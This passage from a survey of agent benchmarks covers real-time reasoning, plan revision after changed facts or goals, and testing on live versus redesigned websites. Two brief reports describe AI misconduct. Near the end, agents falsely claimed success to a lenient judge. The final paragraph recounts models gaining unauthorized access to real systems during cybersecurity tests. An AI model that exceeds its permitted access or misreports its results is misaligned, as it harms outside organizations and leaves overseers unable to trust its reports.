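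Tokens are also an imperfect unit for comparing models, because different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. Wen and colleagues warn against using their gym to compare models from different developers for this reason. The chosen rate can also change the ranking. At 64 tokens per second and low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34% and Kimi K3 scored 24%. At 128 tokens per second, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32% and Kimi K3 scored 58%. A token-clock ranking is therefore more convincing if it holds at several rates.

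Whether a slow response is the model's fault depends on what caused the delay. Gemini 3.8 Flash had ten seconds per move in Gomoku, a board game. It noted the deadline in its reasoning but kept rechecking coordinates, and its first move took 1,501 tokens and 12.5 seconds. Either a faster server or a shorter answer would have let it meet the deadline, and the model had the information it needed to stop earlier. A model can't be expected to foresee a sudden queue at the server, so a test of the model alone should exclude such delays.

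Running the same tasks with the clock paused and in real time gives the most useful information for deciding whether to use an agent. Claude Opus 5 at high effort failed 30% of tasks with the clock paused, which suggests problems that speed alone won't fix. Its success rate was 56 percentage points lower in real time, and it might regain up to that much by responding faster or using time better. In rebooking, an agent can usually read the fare rules slowly without harm, but the purchase may need to be tested in real time.

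### Training models to act in time

AgileThinker divides the work between two models according to a fixed schedule. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, from November 26, 2026, instead trains a single model to decide when to stop thinking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on Snake and Frogger, a road-crossing game. They measured time in tokens, and each step lasted 50 to 400 tokens, so the games ran far faster than those in the Real-Time Reasoning Gym.

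They combined three changes to ordinary training:

1. The model practices in games that keep moving while it reasons.
2. New observations enter its reasoning as soon as they appear, instead of only after its next action.
3. Training starts at a slow 1,600 tokens per step and gradually speeds up.

The researchers added these changes one at a time in Snake. The table gives the average reward, out of 1, on the kinds of task used in training.

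| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Game keeps moving | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Speed increases gradually | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

Practice in a moving game made the largest difference on average. Seeing new observations while reasoning helped most at the slower speed, and the gradual increase helped most at the faster ones. On a kind of Snake task the model had not practiced, the full method scored 0.89, 0.73 and 0.60.

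AgileThinker did much worse in these experiments, with an average reward of only 18% on unfamiliar tasks. This is compatible with its earlier success because it now used a small model trained in games that pause while the model thinks, and each step allowed far fewer tokens.

The researchers also examined how agents failed in an unfamiliar version of Frogger, in which the frog has to cross the road and return. They separated logic errors, in which the agent makes a bad move, from real-time errors, in which a car hits the frog before the agent moves. At 50 tokens per step, a model that had to answer within a fixed token limit lost no games to real-time errors but lost 75.8% to logic errors. The model with all three changes won 69.3% of games and lost 19.0% to real-time errors and 11.7% to logic errors.

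These results come from one small model in simple games with a few possible moves. The method also requires control over how fast the environment runs, which trainers don't have in the physical world. Each training run ended at the speed used in its test, so the results don't show whether a model could adjust to a speed it hadn't trained at.

The model trained in games that pause while it thinks made no fatal moves in the unfamiliar Frogger task at any speed. But it won only 49.2% of games at 400 tokens per step and none at 50, because cars hit the frog while the model was thinking. None of these failures would have appeared in a test that paused the game.

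## Experiments that change facts, rules or goals during a task

An agent with plenty of time to think can still fail if it keeps to a plan that no longer fits the situation. Suppose an agent has found the stranded traveler two connecting flights for tonight and reserved a hotel room at the destination. The airline then cancels the first flight. The agent might miss the change and pay for the second flight. It might notice the cancellation but revise the plan badly, for example by choosing a replacement that lands after the second flight has left. Or it might find a route that works but needlessly switch hotels and lose the traveler's deposit.

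When facts, rules or goals change during a task, an agent can miss the change, notice it but fail to revise its approach correctly, or revise more than it needs to. Most success rates, including Gaia2's for its Adaptability tasks, don't separate missed changes from failed revisions, and many count an excessive revision as a success.

### Travel planning with fixed facts

In early tests of travel planning, nothing changed during the task. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, a different team from the one behind OSWorld) gives agents a written request and a closed database of nearly four million records, most of them flights. The agent has six tools for searching the database and up to 30 steps to produce an itinerary for three, five or seven days. Code then checks the itinerary against eight commonsense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and against the traveler's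 own requirements, such as a budget or a type of room. The itinerary passes only if it meets all of them.

GPT-4 passed on 0.6% of the requests, and the other four models passed on none. Agents called tools with the wrong arguments, repeated failed actions and lost track of constraints. All-or-nothing scoring lowers pass rates, but it can't alone explain a rate this low, because an agent that met each of ten constraints 90% of the time, independently, would still pass on 35% of requests.

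The 0.6% figure comes from models from early 2024 and is weak evidence about current ones. Some later systems also leave the constraints to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which a language model translates the request into code for a solver, so the model doesn't have to track every constraint itself.

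The obstacles in TravelPlanner are present from the start. For example, while gathering information, an agent may find no flights from Seattle to San Francisco, which represents a sold-out route. Xie and colleagues kept the database fixed so that every agent would see the same facts, which means that a finished plan never stops working. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) adds requests that the agent should recognize as unsolvable and conversations in which it has to draw out the user's preferences, but its tools also return stored results.

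TravelPlanner's agents read only text. ReasonMap and MapTab use images of maps, but their questions are fixed, so neither tests whether a model can change its route after a station closes.

### Changes that the user announces

*Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed database, covering 40 Chinese cities, but the requirements change over a conversation of three to five user messages. The user may add a child to the party, lower the budget, ask for something ambiguous, or report rain or a closed attraction. After each message, the agent must return a complete itinerary, ask a question, or explain that no plan is possible. There are 153 conversations, with 570 user messages in total.

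The test keeps a hidden list of the requirements in force and updates it after every message:

current requirements = (previous requirements + added ones) − canceled ones

A hotel requirement from the first message therefore still applies after the fourth unless the user has withdrawn it. The request fulfillment score covers the newest changes, and the intent preservation score covers everything that should still hold. Response accuracy measures whether the agent chose the right kind of response.

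Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of 18 models overall, scoring 0.74 out of 1 for request fulfillment and 0.77 for intent preservation. In the conversations about disruptions, its response accuracy was 0.90, but its request fulfillment fell to 0.60. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model reliably detects disruptions but often revises the itinerary incorrectly.

However, the 0.90 is weak evidence that the model detected the disruption. It shows that the model returned an itinerary, which is normally the right kind of response, but a model that ignored the news and returned its old itinerary would get the same credit. The disruption also appears in the user's message, so the agent never has to discover it. These scores mostly don't measure excessive revision, because a model can rewrite the whole trip without penalty if the new version meets every requirement.

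Accumulated requirements caused more trouble than single disruptions. In the longest conversations, an ambiguous third message lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's request fulfillment to 0.41.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DYNAREV*, moved the change into the middle of the work. Their 181 tasks are set on websites, which the agent reads as accessibility trees. In one of their examples, a user asks for a daytime flight from New York to Los Angeles. Once the agent has seen the search results, the user sends a new instruction, which can be of three types:

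- An addition keeps the earlier requirements, as in "Only consider nonstop flights."
- An override replaces one, for example by asking for an overnight flight instead.
- A conditional override depends on what the agent finds. Overnight flights might become acceptable only if daytime ones cost over $150 more.

A language model monitors the agent's progress and sends each instruction when the agent reaches a certain stage, such as seeing the first results. Sending instructions after a fixed number of steps would be simpler, but agents take different routes, so the same instruction would reach one agent before its search and another after it.

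The same model then checks the final answer and the pages the agent visited against each requirement, and a task counts as completed if all are met. Gemini 3.8 Flash met the largest share of requirements, 73.5% on average, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash completed the most tasks, 43.1%. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 28.2%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was also the judge, so the scoring may have favored its own runs. Some failures were unrelated to revision, because an agent that got stuck before the user's next message also failed the requirements in that message.

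DynaRev comes closer than Trip+ to measuring missed changes. A judge looked at the agent's actions just after each new instruction and decided whether they fit the new goal. They did for 67% to 69% of instructions, depending on the model. But these first actions poorly predicted how many of the revised requirements the agent would meet. Gemini 3.8 Flash met 72.0% of them when its first actions fit the new goal and 69.6% when they didn't. The gap was largest for GPT-6.1 Sol, at 58.7% and 46.5%. Agents evidently often adapted later, or reacted correctly and then failed. In one run, an agent worked out that a condition had made a cheaper option acceptable, then chose the more expensive one.

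### Changing more than necessary

Yuan and colleagues measured excessive revision directly. They took itineraries that a traveler had accepted, made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable, and compared three ways of revising the plan.

Suppose the accepted itinerary has a 9:00 flight, a hotel in the old town and a museum visit at 15:00. The airline then cancels the flight. Switching to an 11:00 flight that arrives in time for the museum visit is enough to repair the itinerary.

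In *full replanning*, a language model extracts the requirements, such as the dates and budget, from the original request, and a solver builds a new itinerary from whatever is still available. The solver doesn't use the old itinerary, so the traveler may get the 11:00 flight along with a different hotel and museum.

*Hierarchical repair* uses a program called IPyHOPPER and no language model. The program arranges the accepted itinerary as a tree, with tasks such as reaching the city at the higher levels and actions such as taking the 9:00 flight at the bottom. It simulates the trip, finds that the flight fails, and looks for another way to reach the city. If no alternative fits, it moves up the tree and redoes a larger part of the trip.

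*Local editing* gives a language model the request, the itinerary, the disruption and the updated data. The model can add, replace or delete items. In this example, it would replace the flight and leave the rest unchanged. The model gets two rounds of editing for one disruption and one more for each additional disruption.

In the table, the two methods with a language model use Gemini 3.8 Flash. The repair rates cover 375 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once, all of which had a solution. The other columns cover only the successful repairs.

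| Method | One disruption: repaired | Changes made | Itinerary kept | Several disruptions: repaired | Changes made | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 96.0% | 6.6 | 65% | 93.0% | 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 95.7% | 1.0 | 93% | 89.0% | 2.2 | 87% |
| Local editing | 83.7% | 1.0 | 93% | 67.0% | 2.1 | 86% |

Success rate alone doesn't distinguish full replanning from hierarchical repair for single disruptions. But in the 346 cases that both repaired, full replanning made 6.8 changes on average and hierarchical repair made one. Since one change was enough, full replanning made nearly six unnecessary changes per itinerary on average.

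The solver followed its instructions, which did not include keeping the old itinerary. Whether the extra changes do any harm depends on what the traveler has already booked. A completely new itinerary may be just as good if nothing is paid for, but if the hotel is non-refundable, it may be worse than a plan that keeps the hotel and uses a less convenient flight.

Local editing preserved as much of the itinerary as hierarchical repair but failed more often, especially when several disruptions occurred together. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it repaired 46 of 50 itineraries that had lost a flight and a hotel, but only 19 of 50 that had also lost an attraction. The two groups contained different itineraries, so the number of disruptions may not explain the whole difference. For single disruptions, local editing also used more tokens than full replanning, about 23,500 per case compared with about 1,400.

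Another 125 cases had no solution because the user required a hotel that was no longer available. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the language model, all three methods recognized that these cases were unsolvable. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, local editing recognized all of them, but full replanning missed 40.

Every method received a list of what had become unavailable, so none of these results test whether a method would notice a change on its own. The results also compare particular implementations, which had different limits on how many alternatives they could try.

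A web agent can similarly discard useful work by starting over. Zhang and colleagues compared several ways for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to handle new instructions in DynaRev. When the agent continued from where it was, it met 64.7% of the requirements. Merging all the instructions so far into one, without resetting the browser, raised the figure to 71.8% and reduced the number of steps. Resetting the browser lowered the figure to 58.6% without merged instructions and 52.5% with them. Part of this loss comes from the 100-step limit, which an agent reaches sooner if it must repeat searches. For the rebooking agent, the best response to "nonstop only" is probably to restate the whole request and filter the results already on the screen.

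### Changes the agent has to discover

In the tests so far, somebody tells the agent what has changed. In AdaPlanBench, a household-planning benchmark by Liu and colleagues, the agent learns of a constraint only after proposing a plan that breaks it. For example, if the agent suggests an iron to remove the wrinkles from a suit, a simulated user may answer that there is no iron at home. If it then suggests another hot tool, it may learn that the user is worried about high heat. The constraints exist from the beginning, and only the agent's knowledge of them changes. In the main experiment, each of the 307 tasks had about 20 hidden constraints based on the available tools and 22 based on the user's preferences.

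A plan succeeds if it breaks no constraint and three judge models give it an average of at least 4 out of 5 for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. GPT-5 had the highest success rate of ten models, at 67.75%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's was only 34.5%, although 91.2% of its runs ended with a plan that broke no constraint. Most of its failures were therefore plans that met the user's constraints but that the judges rated too low.

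Models also kept breaking constraints they already knew about, which ended about 18% of runs early on average. To find out whether forgetting was the main problem, Liu and colleagues added a list of all the revealed constraints to every turn. With the list, the share of runs ending in a plan that broke no constraint typically rose by 5 to 15 percentage points, but the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models tested. Even with the reminder, the models struggled to find another way to do the task.

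Feedback on plan quality had a different side effect. When the researchers told models which of the judges' criteria they had failed, success rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that broke no constraint fell by about 20 points for two proprietary models and 40 for two open-weight ones. The models often undid something that had been right while fixing a weakness.

A person's preferences can also change without announcement. *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes 505 multiple-choice questions about simulated users, based on conversation histories that average about 175,000 tokens. In one example, a user enjoys intense hiking, avoids it after an injury and takes up light trail walks after recovering. The agent has to infer each change from ordinary requests and choose the suggestion that fits the user now. Eight models answered 47.3% of the questions correctly on average,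 compared with 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

The agents in this part kept notes on the conversations, so Xu and colleagues could check whether they had recorded a relevant preference. In a closer analysis, the notes contained all the necessary evidence for 72.5% of the questions, but only 40.5% of the answers were correct. Missing evidence can explain some of the errors, but in many cases the agent had recorded the change and still chose wrongly.

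Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, combined several kinds of change in a text-based game. The player has to collect three keys and leave through a door within a limited number of steps, but sees only nearby squares, sometimes incorrectly. Dangerous squares can spread at every step. Every 25 steps, the "weather" may change how reliably actions work. Every 50 steps, the player jumps to another square. Every 100 steps, its abilities change, so that moving may fail more often or looking around may use more energy. The player may see a log message that the environment has shifted, but has to work out what is different.

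The researchers ran 50 games on each of three grid sizes. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash escaped in 22% to 50% of them, depending on the model and grid size, while Qwen3-235B almost never escaped. These rates measure adaptation less well than the design suggests, because the four stronger models' successful games on the two smaller grids lasted only 23 to 55 steps on average. Many must have ended before the first jump, and most before the player's abilities changed. Success on those grids probably depended more on searching a partly hidden map than on adapting to later changes.

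### Comparisons with an unchanged task

To tell whether changes during a task caused a low score, we need scores on the same task without the changes. Several of these tests have no such baseline. Trip+ has no version in which the user states every requirement in the first message, and AdaPlanBench's main experiments don't include one that lists all the constraints at the start. Yuan and colleagues begin with itineraries that already work, so they don't measure how much harder it is to repair an itinerary than to plan one.

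DynaRev has the most direct comparison. Zhang and colleagues gave agents 30 tasks, with either all the requirements at once or the same requirements in stages. Staging the requirements raised the score in 32% of model-task pairs, lowered it in 28% and left it unchanged in 40%. The share of requirements met rose by about 14 percentage points for Qwen3.8 Flash and 10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, but fell by 14 for Claude Opus 5.5, 3 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The average across the five models rose by about one point.

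Receiving requirements one at a time can plausibly help an agent by leading it through the task in manageable stages, or hurt it by forcing it to redo a search. Most models did need more steps in the staged version.

In this comparison, however, the user only added information and never withdrew a requirement, so the agent never had to abandon something it had been told to do. The comparison shows that late information is not harmful in itself, at least for these tasks, but it doesn't show how agents cope when a change, such as the canceled flight, makes their earlier work wrong.

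Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested individual changes with all the others switched off. More disruption sometimes seemed to help. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it jumped to another square every 10 steps, perhaps because the jumps let it see more of the map. But each result comes from only five games, so many of these differences may be due to chance.

EvoArena changes the environment between tasks rather than during them. Its terminal tasks, which an agent does by typing commands, are based on 89 existing tasks, most of which have four altered versions. In one series, the goal is always to publish a web page on a certain port, but the publishing method, folder and permissions change between versions. Each version comes with its own instructions.

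Eight models completed 43.6% of the terminal tasks on average, but they completed every version in a series only 21.5% of the time. At the average rate, five independent attempts would all succeed only 1.6% of the time, so an agent that could complete one version could often complete the others. The main results do not show how much the alterations lowered success, because they give no separate score for the 89 original tasks, and repeated success is rarer than a single success even when nothing changes, as with pass^k.

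Unlike most of these benchmarks, EvoArena's programming tasks check for unwanted changes. They follow the real history of 12 software projects, and the agent makes one update at a time. Some tests check the new feature, and others check that existing features still work. After each task, the researchers apply the project's real update instead of the agent's, so mistakes do not carry over into the next task. Among three models that Xu and colleagues examined, an average of 9.1% of updates broke something that had worked before. This figure includes faulty edits as well as unnecessary ones, so it is only a rough measure of excessive revision.

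The rate fell to 6.3% when the agents could consult a record of each earlier change, with the old version, the new version and the reason. In the terminal tasks, the same kind of record raised the share of series completed from 21.5% to 27.6%, while success on single tasks rose only from 43.6% to 46.0%.

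## Tests on live and redesigned websites

Most of the experiments so far ran in simulators or on websites that researchers built for testing. A real airline's website has pop-ups, unusual menus and checks that block automated visitors, and the airline may redesign it at any time. Since 2023, test makers have moved closer to these conditions, first by saving real pages, then by hosting working copies of websites, and then by sending agents to the live web.

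### From stored pages to live websites

Mind2Web (2023) consists of stored pages from 137 real websites and recordings of people completing tasks on them. It covers many page designs, so it can show whether a model picks the right button on an unfamiliar site. But Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) point out in *An Illusion of Progress* that the stored copies are incomplete, so an agent can only follow the recorded route.

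WebArena and VisualWebArena removed this limit by hosting working copies of websites. An agent can make a mistake, notice it and go back, and the tester can restore the site afterward. But copying a modern website in full is difficult, so these tests contain only a few sites. WebArena's 812 tasks can give a precise score for its own sites but little evidence about others. The copies also keep the same design until the researchers change it.

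WebVoyager, from 2024, tests agents on 15 live websites, where they encounter current pages and pop-ups. Testers can't access a live site's internal state, so they can't use code to check whether an order exists, as they could on a self-hosted shop. Instead, a person or a model has to judge success from the agent's actions, screenshots and final answer.

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *WebRetriever*, compare the sizes of these tests with their own:

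| Test | What the agent uses | Websites | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | Stored pages | 137 | 1,341 |
| WebArena | Self-hosted copies | 4 | 812 |
| VisualWebArena | Self-hosted copies | 3 | 910 |
| WebVoyager | Live websites | 15 | 643 |
| Online-Mind2Web | Live websites | 136 | 300 |
| WebRetriever | Live websites | 800 | 1,550 |

A live test is not necessarily harder than a self-hosted one, since the choice of tasks can matter more than whether the website is live. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) cites earlier results in which Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, scored close to 90% on WebVoyager's live sites but 58% on WebArena's self-hosted copies, where people scored 78%.

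### Why scores on live websites fell in 2025

Like Operator, the web agent Browser Use scored near 90% on WebVoyager, according to its developers. Xue and colleagues suspected that the tasks were too easy. A language model had generated many of them from modified Mind2Web tasks, and many required little navigation.

Xue and colleagues built a simple search agent that writes a Google query, opens one of the results and looks for the answer on that page, without doing anything else on the website. It succeeded on 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks, so about half of the benchmark did not require an agent that can operate a website.

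Their replacement, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found 47% no longer worked or had outdated recordings. They kept 167 tasks, rewrote 24, took 34 from an earlier live version called Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. A task counts as easy if a person needs at most five steps and hard if they need at least eleven. The simple search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample. It solved about half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones.

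Xue and colleagues then tested six agents and had people judge every run. Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Browser Use scored 30.0%, far below the figure its developers had reported for WebVoyager. SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024, scored highest of the four, so several newer agents showed no measurable improvement over it.

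Both benchmarks use live websites, so these drops do not measure the difference between static and live tests. The new tasks were harder, and WebVoyager's automatic judge had often accepted agents' false claims of success. Xue and colleagues also told the agents not to use Google Search. This restriction makes the test a better measure of navigation but less like ordinary use, since a traveler who needs an airline's fare rules would not mind if the agent found them through Google.

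Agents succeeded much less often on longer tasks. Average success fell by 31.6 percentage points from easy to medium tasks and by another 15.4 from medium to hard ones. Compounding errors could explain the drop, but so could other factors, as with InteractiveBench's longer tasks.

Operator's most common error, accounting for 57.7% of the total, was setting a filter or sorting option wrongly or not at all. It often overlooked numbers and dates in the request. Such an agent might search the right route for the stranded traveler but fail to limit the results to tonight. A self-hosted website with good filters could have exposed the same fault. Operator was also slow, taking 2.6 times as many steps as a person on the tasks it completed and up to 44 minutes on difficult ones.

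### Online-Mind2Web scores in 2026

Reported scores have risen steeply since then. Steel's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard, last updated on April 16, 2026, lists 97.0% for Browser Use's cloud agent, 93.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 90.5% for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. Steel warns that these results come from different judges and are not directly comparable. A more lenient judge could easily produce the gap between 90.5% and 97.0%, which is about 20 tasks.

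The highest score that Steel marks as a human evaluation is 78.7%, which Yutori reported for its own agent, Navigator. OSU NLP Group, which created the benchmark, ranks human-judged and automatically judged results separately. It also requires agents to start on the named website, because an agent that starts from Google may choose an easier site for the same task.

Princeton University has stopped adding new models to its *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, so the scores there are much lower. The best is 42.3%, for GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold. GPT-5 also scored 32.0%, apparently with the Browser Use scaffold, so the scaffold alone may account for a difference of about 31 tasks.

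OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, with an improved scaffold, completed tasks on "the Mind2Web benchmark" (presumably the live version) 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Speed matters for tasks like rebooking, but this figure doesn't measure how often the model succeeds.

The 2025 result that most agents fail about 70% of the tasks is clearly out of date. It is less clear how close the best agents are to solving the benchmark, because the top scores rely on developers judging their own agents. If the scores above 90% are accurate, the best agents fail only 10 to 30 tasks, which is too few to tell them apart reliably.

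WebRetriever includes tasks in which the agent must reach the right page and then extract an answer from text, a document or a chart. Dong and colleagues found that agents' scores for navigation alone differed greatly from their scores for complete tasks. An agent helping a stranded traveler, for example, might open the right fare-rules page but fail to work out whether the ticket is refundable.

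### The same websites more than a decade later

To measure how much a redesign affects an agent, researchers have to give it the same task on the old and new versions of a site, because they cannot determine the effect from a score on one date.

In *LIVEWEB-IE*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this for web extraction, the automatic collection of data from many similar pages. In the methods they compared, a language model looks at one page and writes a rule for locating an item, such as a film's title, in the page's code. An ordinary program then applies the rule to other pages from the same site.

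The researchers took old pages from SWDE, a public dataset from the early 2010s. They chose ten pages from each of ten websites about films or basketball players and captured the current versions in November 2025. They used only pages where the correct answer was still present and unchanged, so outdated facts cannot explain a lower score.

They scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of extracted values that are correct, and recall is the share of correct values that the program extracts. With GPT-4o as the model, the F1 scores out of 100 were:

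| Method | Old pages | Current pages | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought: writes the rule in one attempt | 82.6 | 69.0 | 13.7 |
| Reflexion: revises the rule after failures | 90.7 | 73.9 | 16.8 |
| AutoScraper: removes irrelevant code before writing the rule | 92.7 | 77.8 | 14.8 |
| Visual Grounding Scraper: uses screenshots to find the item | 94.5 | 86.4 | 8.2 |

The first three methods, the baselines, lost about 15 points on average, and about 17 with Qwen-2.5-72B, a large open-weight model. With GPT-4o, precision on the current pages stayed at around 98% or higher while recall fell to 70–79%, so the rules mostly missed values rather than returning wrong ones.

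The Visual Grounding Scraper is Yang and colleagues' own method. It shows the model screenshots to find the relevant part of the page, labels possible items with set-of-marks and supplies only the code around the chosen item. Yang and colleagues conclude that this makes the method more robust to redesigns. The F1 scores support this conclusion, but with GPT-4o the method's recall fell by 17 points, more than for two of the three baselines. The evidence is clearer with Qwen-2.5-72B, where the method's F1 and recall both fell less than any baseline's.

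Redesign may not explain the whole drop. The old dataset preserves mainly text and basic page structure, so some of its pages have missing images or overlapping text, while the current pages are complete. The old pages have also been public for more than a decade, so the models may have seen them in training. Ten websites are too few to reliably estimate how much scores would fall across the web.

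### TimeWarp: the same goals in six designs

On a live site, the content, layout and bot defenses can all change at once. Ishmam and Marino built TimeWarp in 2026 to change the design while keeping the content and goals fixed. Its three self-hosted websites are an encyclopedia made from Simple English Wikipedia, a news site made from Wikinews articles, and a shop with about 1.18 million products collected from Amazon.

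Each website has six designs. Five imitate successive periods of web design and are based on archived pages. The sixth is a plain baseline layout. The researchers checked their versions against archived examples but do not claim to reproduce the pages of particular years exactly.

The designs differ in how they work as well as how they look. The oldest encyclopedia design puts the search box at the bottom of the page and has no table of contents or search suggestions. The current-style news site hides its search box behind an icon, and the current-style shop has pop-up advertisements. Shop pages average between 4.4 and 34.7 interactive elements, depending on the design.

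The benchmark has 231 goals, which make 1,386 tasks across the six designs. For one goal, the agent starts in the encyclopedia and has to order the cheapest available nuts from the shop, then report the confirmation code. Programs check nearly all the answers. Ishmam and Marino set aside 128 goals in each design (768 tasks) for training, which leaves 103 per design for testing.

The main result is clearest for Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small model that accepts images. The table gives its percentage success rate for three kinds of input, averaged over three runs.

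| Input | 1 (oldest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (current style) | 6 (plain) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 | 7.4 |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7 | 22.0 | 24.6 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 23.9 | 8.1 |
| Screenshot with set-of-marks | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 | 18.8 |

With text, the best and worst designs differed by 7 to 8 points. Some of this is probably chance, since the highest and lowest of six such averages could be expected to differ by up to about 6 points even if the design made no difference. With labeled screenshots, the range was 18.8 points, which is much too large for chance to explain.

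Ishmam and Marino suggest that redesigns change a page's appearance more than its code. A screenshot also shows only part of a long page, so an agent may have to scroll to the bottom to see the search box. The accessibility tree lists the box even when it is out of view.

Agents also scored higher overall with text (23% to 24%) than with labeled screenshots (11.9%). But about three quarters of the goals don't require visual information, so the advantage of text might have been smaller if more goals had depended on pictures.

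Labeled screenshots increased sensitivity to design more for some models than for others. For Gemma-3 12B, the range was 7.4 points with labeled screenshots and 6.5 to 7.2 with text. With plain screenshots it was only 2.6 points, although the average score was also low, at 8.8%. Ishmam and Marino's conclusion that visual agents are more vulnerable is therefore based mainly on results from two versions of Qwen-3 VL.

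In each design, people achieved 100 of the 103 goals (97.1%). The scores are identical partly because of how the test was run. Participants attempted each goal in one randomly chosen design, then repeated only the goals they had failed and some harder ones in all six. The researchers evidently assumed that an easy goal solved in one design could also be solved in the others. Still, the goals that seemed most likely to cause trouble remained solvable in every design.

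### Small models and inconsistent results

All the agents in the main TimeWarp experiments used small open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Ishmam and Marino chose them because they also wanted to train the agents, which requires access to a model's weights. The results do not show how sensitive the leading models of 2026 are to website redesigns.

Evidence that stronger models do much better is limited. GPT-5, which was used to produce training examples, completed 98.6% of the training tasks across all six designs, but it received the expected result and a plan that people had checked. With plans that people had not refined, it completed 60% to 70% of a small sample. GPT-5 worked from accessibility trees, so neither figure measures its ability to use labeled screenshots of an old design.

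Ishmam and Marino also calculated a flip rate, the share of goals that an agent completes in at least one design but fails in at least one other. It was 75% for Qwen-3 4B, a text model. They attribute such failures to the design, because the goal must have been solvable. But an agent can also fail by chance. If an agent had a 20% chance of success on every attempt, regardless of design, and tried each goal once in each of the six designs, its expected flip rate would be 1 − 0.8⁶ − 0.2⁶, or about 74%. Qwen-3 4B's actual success rate was 20.4%, so its flip rate alone is not evidence that the design matters.

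### Text or screenshots after a redesign

Screenshots made extraction more robust in LiveWeb-IE, while text made agents more robust in TimeWarp. The tasks explain much of the difference. In LiveWeb-IE, the model uses a screenshot to choose a small piece of code, then writes a rule from that code. In TimeWarp, the agent has to navigate several pages, so missing one search box can stop it from reaching the answer. The models tested in LiveWeb-IE were also larger.

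A rebooking agent could use the accessibility tree to help find a button that has moved off screen, and a screenshot to help identify the right fare among many similar entries in the code. Neither experiment tested this combination over a full task with a strong model.

### Training on one design or several

Training can make an agent depend on a particular website design. Before training, Qwen-3 4B completed 18% to 23% of the TimeWarp goals, depending on the design. After training on the oldest design alone, its score rose slightly on that design, to 23.0%, but fell from 18.8% to 9.7% on the current-style one. Testing only on the oldest design would not have revealed this drop.

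Training on the first five designs raised the score to about 31% on those designs and to 29.7% on the sixth, which the model had not seen in training. Part of this gain may come from having about five times as many examples. Ishmam and Marino give a theoretical reason why variety should help as well. With high probability,

loss on a new design ≤ training loss + B√(L/(2kM)) + B√(L/(2k))

Here k is the number of designs used in training, M is the number of examples from each, and B is the largest possible loss on one example. L is a constant that depends on how many models training could produce and on the chosen level of confidence. Adding designs increases k and shrinks both terms, while adding examples from the same designs increases M and shrinks only the middle term.

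The constants are far too large for the formula to predict a score. It also assumes that designs are random draws from one distribution, while real websites develop from their own earlier versions. But a similar argument applies to testing, since adding more tasks on the same four websites makes their average score more precise without reducing the uncertainty about how different another website might be.

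### The costs of live testing

Researchers cannot repeat a live test exactly, because the pages may have changed. Xue and colleagues found that nearly half of the Mind2Web tasks they checked had become unusable or had outdated recordings about two years after the benchmark's release. They promise to replace Online-Mind2Web tasks that stop working with others of similar difficulty. This keeps the benchmark usable, but scores from 2025 and 2026 may come from different pages and partly different tasks.

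Researchers can make live results more stable by asking only about facts that rarely change. Yang and colleagues did this in LiveWeb-IE's main benchmark, which includes facts such as past sports results but not current stock prices. The same rule would exclude most of the rebooking task, because the traveler needs tonight's seats and fares.

Archived websites can only partly replace live ones in tests. The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine stores old pages, but an agent gets an error if it opens a page the archive did not save. The archive also limits how quickly visitors can request pages, which makes large tests impractical.

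Many live websites block bots, often with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. Xue and colleagues excluded sites with strong protection from Online-Mind2Web, so a high score applies to websites that allow agents. The same agent may be useless on an airline's site that blocks it. Ishmam and Marino expect these restrictions to tighten.

Yang and colleagues got permission from the owners of all 15 websites in their main benchmark. This avoids conflicts but limits the choice of sites. At least four of the 15 exist for practicing or testing web extraction, so they may be simpler than commercial sites whose owners discourage extraction.

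Live testing can also affect people outside the test. An order, message or form submitted on a live website reaches a real organization, while a wrong order in a self-hosted shop has no consequences. Testers may not realize that an agent has live access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

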